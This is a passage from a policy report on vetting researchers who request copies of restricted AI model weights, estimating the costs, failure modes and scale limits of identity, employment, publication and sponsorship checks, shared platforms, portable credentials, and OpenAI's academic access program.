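Now suppose the host gives all 210 applicants access to a sandbox and finds that only 30 of the honest ones still need a copy of the weights. All 10 dishonest ones ask for a copy too. Because a refusal does less harm when applicants have the sandbox, the reviewer can be much stricter and approves 60% of the honest requests and 5% of the dishonest ones. Eighteen honest people get the weights, along with an average of 0.5 dishonest ones. Another 12 honest people have less access than their work requires, but none of the 200 honest applicants is shut out completely.

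## What would it take to vet thousands of requests?

A reviewer can vet an unusual applicant with a few calls and an hour of reading. A host that receives 5,000 requests a year can't do this for everyone, so it has to decide which checks each applicant gets and in what order. In the estimates below, staff time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute.

| Check | Cost to the host per applicant | Time to decision | What it establishes | Main way it fails | What limits its scale |
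|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | $1 (estimated) | Minutes (estimated) | Control of a mailbox at the institution | A bought, stolen or look-alike account | Unfamiliar domains that staff must look up |
| Campus login | Under $1 (estimated) | Minutes (estimated) | A current account and a broad job category | A stolen password | Universities that haven't joined or send too little |
| Commercial identity check | $0.33 to $3 in fees (sourced), $1.50 in staff time (estimated) | Under five minutes (sourced) | A real person who matches a document | A borrowed identity or a good forgery | Honest people whom the software rejects |
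| Publications and ORCID | $13 (estimated) | One to five days (estimated) | A history of research under that name | Someone else's papers, or bought authorship | Staff who read the records |
| Peer vouching | $10 (estimated) | One to two weeks (estimated) | A colleague's knowledge of the person | Favors and bribes | Whom the applicant happens to know |
| Screening for fronts | $3 (estimated) | A day, or two weeks if flagged (estimated) | Owners and ties that appear in public records | Ties that nobody wrote down | False flags |
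| Project review | $60 (estimated) | One to two weeks (estimated) | Whether the work needs a copy of the weights | A plausible but false description | Reviewers who know the field |
| University sponsorship | $90 (estimated), plus $67 for the university (sourced) | Two to four weeks (estimated) | An institution that accepts responsibility | Officials who sign for people they don't know | A separate agreement with each university |
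| Top-secret investigation | $5,890 (sourced) | 243 days (sourced) | Past conduct, finances and contacts | A change of heart after approval | Open only to US citizens whom an agency needs |

The sourced figures come from vendors' price lists, Anthropic's help page, NIH's paperwork estimate, and the clearance prices and times given earlier. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-time cost of an identity service or an ORCID check at under $2 per user. That fits the vendors' fees but leaves out the cost of having someone read the ORCID record, which makes up nearly all of the $13.

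### Cheap checks first

In sequential screening, everyone takes the cheapest check and only those who pass go on to the next one. With three checks, the average cost per requester is

c₁ + p₁·c₂ + p₁·p₂·c₃

where *c* is the cost of a check and *p* is the share of people taking it who pass. Each further check adds another term.

Suppose the email check costs $1 per request and 80% of requesters pass it. The identity check costs about $3, half for the vendor and half for staff who help honest people the software rejected, and 90% of those checked pass. Reading the publication record costs $13. The average cost per request is then $1 + 0.8 × $3 + 0.8 × 0.9 × $13, or $12.76.

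A stricter design adds two checks, project review and sponsorship, for the 70% of applicants who pass the record check. Project review takes an hour per applicant, and 70% pass. Sponsorship costs the host $90 per applicant if four people apply from each university. Of that, $60 is the applicant's share of the time spent agreeing on terms, and $30 is for handling the individual approval. We assume that 80% get a signature. The table below compares the three designs for 5,000 requests a year, counting one full-time job as 1,700 hours. All its figures are estimates.

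| Design | Cost per requester | Cost per year | Staff hours | Full-time staff | Typical wait | People approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email only | $1 | $5,000 | 83 | 0.05 | Same day | 4,000 |
| Email, identity and record | $12.76 | $63,800 | 963 | 0.6 | Up to a week | 2,520 |
| All of these, plus project review and sponsorship | $74.75 | $373,760 | 6,129 | 3.6 | Three to seven weeks | 1,411 |

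Running all five checks on everyone would cost the host $835,000, so screening in sequence saves more than half. The pass rates are guesses, and the total is sensitive to them. If 90% of people passed the record check instead of 70%, the strictest design would cost about $462,000.

A host should order its checks by what each costs per person it screens out, *c* / (1 − *p*), rather than by price alone, and start with the lowest. Project review costs $200 by this measure and sponsorship $450, so project review should come first. Reversing them would cost another $37,800 a year, and university officials would sign for hundreds of projects that the host then refused.

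The formula can mislead because it counts every refusal as a saving, including the wrong ones. In the example, 1,000 people fail the email check. Suppose 500 of them are honest researchers without an institutional address, and a reviewer spends 45 minutes on each, looking at other evidence. That adds $22,500, or $4.50 per requester, which is a small cost to avoid rejecting those 500 researchers at the first step.

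In the strictest design, the host spends less than three hours on an approved applicant, but the process takes three to seven weeks because the request spends most of that time waiting in someone's inbox. The host could save a week or two by asking the university to sign while the reviewer is still reading the project. This would cost the host about $68,000 more a year, or $48 per approved researcher, and would waste some of the universities' time. The extra cost is probably worth paying for a model that freely downloadable ones may match within a year.

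Even under the strictest design, many people would receive the weights. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, approving 1,411 people creates a 76% chance of at least one leak. A host can afford to vet this many people, but it can't yet safely give all of them a copy.

### Why failure rates can't be multiplied

If three checks each let through 10% of impostors and fail independently, together they let through 10% × 10% × 10%, or one in 1,000. In general, though, an impostor's chance of passing checks A, B and C is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and the second and third terms can be much larger than 10%.

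Suppose 1,000 impostors request access, and 100 of them have taken over a real academic's email account. Only those 100 pass the email check. Suppose 90 of them also pass the publication check, because they are using the name of someone with real papers, and 10 of the other 900 would pass the publication check if it were the only one. Each check on its own then lets through 10% of the impostors.

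| Impostors remaining | If the checks failed independently | If a stolen account also brings the owner's papers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the email check | 100 | 100 |
| After the publication check | 10 | 90 |
| After a live identity check | 1 | 9 |

The publication check removes only 10 of the 100 impostors who passed the email check. The identity check then removes 90% of the rest, because controlling someone's mailbox doesn't make an impostor look like that person. But the identity check works only if the host compares the name on the passport with the name on the account and the papers. Otherwise an impostor can pass by showing their own passport.

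Nine may still be too low, because a real researcher who lends both an email account and a passport defeats all three checks at once. A researcher who intends to give the file to someone else passes every check of identity, employment and publications, however many the host adds. A host choosing another check should ask what would make it fail. A second publication database would fail for the same reason as the first, but a call to the applicant's department, at a number from the university's website, could expose a stolen account.

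Failures among honest applicants also overlap. If applicants must pass five checks, and each check independently rejects 5% of honest applicants, the host refuses about 23% of them. If the same 5% fail every check, the host refuses only 5%, but those people, such as new doctoral students at little-known universities, can't get access even if the host adds a sixth check of the same kind as an alternative.

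### A shared platform

Many developers of restricted models can't afford even the middle design. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the American research consortium EBRC, argues that managed access would be too expensive for the academic groups that usually develop biological AI tools. It also says developers can't judge who should have access until security experts tell them which threats to guard against.

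Carter and Butchello propose that developers share platforms that would host models and decide who may use them. Some platforms would serve an existing community, such as the researchers a particular funder supports. These would suit higher-risk models because their staff would already know something about the users and their projects. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to building a platform for its own tools. Other platforms would be open to everyone and better suited to lower-risk models, which are more numerous and have more varied users.

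A platform could also apply the same standard to everyone and write the license agreements. It would need money for computing, software and user support. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow the access rules. NTI plans to work with partners on a platform that demonstrates managed access.

If a researcher asks four hosts for four different models, a shared platform could cut the cost of vetting by about a third. In the strictest design, each host spends $167 on an applicant who goes through every check, or $668 in total. A shared platform could check the person's email, identity and record once and agree on terms with the university once, for $77. Someone would still have to review each of the four projects and get the university's approval for it, at $90 per project, which brings the total to $437.

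A shared platform also changes what happens when vetting fails. Assume an impostor has a 5% chance of fooling any one reviewer. If four hosts hold copies of the same weights and vet independently, the impostor gets four tries and has about a 19% chance of succeeding. If they use a shared platform that records refusals, the impostor gets one try and has a 5% chance. If the four hosts hold different models, the impostor obtains the same number of models on average either way, but with a shared approval gets all four or none.

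The larger danger is that someone could break into the platform or bribe a staff member, then approve themselves for every model without having to fool anyone. As with a shared exclusion list, a mistaken refusal would also keep an honest researcher from getting access through any host. Each host should therefore do its own project review and make the final decision itself. For the riskiest models, it should also confirm the platform's approval with the applicant's university before releasing the weights.

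### Credentials that travel with the researcher

Hosts could all accept the same digital credential from a researcher instead of joining one platform. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic data, has designed a credential called a passport, which contains signed statements called visas. One visa might confirm a researcher's job, and another that a committee has granted the researcher access to a particular dataset.

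Each GA4GH visa lists its source and the date when the source last confirmed the fact about the researcher. It can also record who made the statement: the researcher, a colleague, a computer system, a signing official or a data access committee. A host could therefore accept statements from signing officials but not from researchers about themselves. But a committee that approved someone for genetic data was mostly judging whether the research respected patients' consent, so its visa is weak evidence about whether the person should have a dangerous model.

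Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, describes a prototype for biology, built at a hackathon in April 2026. It works as follows:

1. A researcher submits evidence of identity, employer and intended use to an issuer.
2. A human reviewer decides which uses to approve. Software may summarize the evidence but can't make the decision.
3. The issuer signs a credential that lists the approved uses and an expiry date, and ties it to a key that the researcher holds.
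4. When the researcher requests a tool or orders DNA, the provider checks the signature, the issuer, the expiry date, the approved uses and whether the person presenting the credential holds the key. It also checks a list of revoked credentials.
5. The provider then applies its own rules, and can still refuse or ask for a manual review.

The provider sees a pseudonym instead of the evidence, so the researcher doesn't have to send a passport scan to every company. An organization that hosts model weights would also need the issuer to agree to reveal the researcher's name after a leak. It would need to know enough about the researcher to review the project, too, which is hard when it has only a pseudonym.

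The prototype passed all 22 tests of what a provider should accept or refuse, and routed eight invented applicants as expected. All the data was synthetic, and the tests simulated the proof that the researcher holds the key. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they didn't assess whether reviewers would recognize an impostor. Chew also says that a credential can't rule out an insider, coercion, or a person who changes after the review.

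### Leaving it to the institutions

Feldman and colleagues propose that universities and other research institutions do most of the vetting. They argue that hosts could start immediately, without new laws, and that a one-time request adds little to the approvals researchers already need. Hosts would save the most time, because checking a few hundred institutions is much faster than checking thousands of people.

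Much of the work shifts from the host to the applicants' universities. In the strictest design, 1,764 applicants reach the sponsorship stage. At NIH's estimate of 75 minutes each, their universities would spend about 2,200 hours on the requests. This is more than one full-time job, spread over some 440 institutions that the host gives nothing in return.

A corrupt or careless official could approve only people at one institution, so failures would be more contained than on a shared platform. But a host that accepts many institutions depends on the weakest of them. If each of 400 institutions had a one in 1,000 chance of signing for an impostor in a given year, there would be a 33% chance that at least one did so.

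These three approaches work well together. A university is best placed to confirm that a researcher works there, and an identity firm is best placed to compare the researcher's face with their passport. A portable credential can give the host both results and their dates, but the host still reads the project description itself.

### Renewals and job changes

The facts behind an approval go out of date at different speeds. A person's identity rarely changes, so a host can rely on an identity check for several years, but a postdoc's job may end within months. Approval of a project should last only as long as the project. A set of separately dated statements, as in a GA4GH passport, is therefore more useful than a single overall approval.

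When a researcher moves to another university, the host can reuse the identity check and publication record, but it has to confirm the new job, get a new signature, and find out what happened to the copy of the weights at the old university. The safest rule is NIH's, which requires researchers to close the project before they leave. A host could shorten the interruption from weeks to days by letting researchers apply through the new university before they leave the old one.

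The renewal workload grows each year. Suppose 1,411 new people get the weights annually, 80% of recipients renew each year, and a renewal takes 20 minutes. In the third year, the host handles about 2,000 renewals, which take 677 hours. At this rate, the host would eventually handle some 5,600 a year, which is more than a full-time job. Hosts can reduce the renewal workload by ending approvals when projects end and by moving people to hosted access once they no longer need a copy.

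A revocation needs to take effect everywhere the approval is accepted. In Chew's prototype, providers check the revocation list each time someone uses a credential, and refuse it if their copy is more than five minutes old and they can't get a new one. This would be annoying for a service that people use all day, but it suits downloads, where waiting an hour for the list to come back online does little harm.

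### How OpenAI vets academics

The estimates above should be compared with programs that have handled real applicants. The largest recent one gives academics free use of ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced that the company would admit 10,000 researchers that summer and 100,000 through 2027. Applicants had to work at a recognized, degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity, so OpenAI doesn't have to look up thousands of unfamiliar organizations.

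The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a letter to its faculty, lists what they had to do in August:

- sign in with a university email address;
- confirm their affiliation through SheerID, a verification company;
- provide a paper from the past three years on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv that lists them as an author;
- briefly describe how they would use ChatGPT in their research.

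For an earlier OpenAI offer to students, SheerID began by looking people up in trusted databases, according to The Mac Observer's *Students Get ChatGPT Plus for Free, But There’s a Catch*. If it does the same for researchers, someone who has taken over a professor's mailbox could probably pass every step, because the database, the email address and the preprint would all match the same real professor. The listed steps don't include a passport, a selfie or a university official's signature.

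This is close to the middle design without the identity check, and OpenAI has shown that it can work on a large scale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by mid-November. OpenAI hasn't said how many reviewers it used, how many applicants failed or how many impostors got in, so the program is evidence about speed, not accuracy. The light checks are reasonable for the program's purpose because OpenAI can close a misused account.

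OpenAI reached part of this scale through invitations. In the summer, each approved researcher could invite up to four people from the same institution, who also had to verify their affiliation. Students couldn't apply but could join by invitation. OpenAI might therefore read as few as one application for every five people. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI's help page for the November round, lowers the limit to two collaborators but lets them come from other academic institutions. An organization that hosts weights could similarly have a project leader name the team, but it should count every person who receives a copy.

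### What happens when everyone applies at once

OpenAI announced the program on July 29. By August 10, it had more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and it put new applicants on a waitlist. At ten minutes per application, ten reviewers would need more than six weeks.

The staffing estimates for 5,000 requests assume that people apply at a steady rate all year, which is unlikely for a new model. Under the strictest design, checking each applicant takes the host under three hours. But if 2,000 people applied in the first two weeks, the last of them would wait about 18 weeks for a team of four to clear the backlog, even if nobody else applied in the meantime.

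OpenAI chose the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants, then switched to order of application after feedback from researchers. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* says that the round on November 23 would award 50,000 grants this way, as part of an expansion to 200,000 researchers. Order of application favors people who have their documents ready, who are often at universities with good research offices. A lottery is fairer to the rest, but applicants can improve their odds by entering under false identities, so a host should complete the identity check before the draw. It could then do the labor-intensive project review only for the winners.

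Smaller programs often review applications in batches. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, which gives out up to $1,000 of credits for using its models, reviews applications once every three months. Someone who applies at a random time waits about six weeks on average for the review to begin, and the credits can take another four weeks to arrive. Compared with this, three to seven weeks for the strictest design looks optimistic unless the host has enough staff to review requests continuously.

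The cost estimate may also be optimistic. NIH handles about as many requests for genetic data as the host in the example, at roughly $1,700 per request, about 23 times the $74.75 estimated here. A host with a single file wouldn't need everything that NIH's figure covers, but the estimate leaves out software, lawyers, managers and appeals. For the strictest design, $373,760 would cover only the reviewing, and the whole program would probably cost several times as much.
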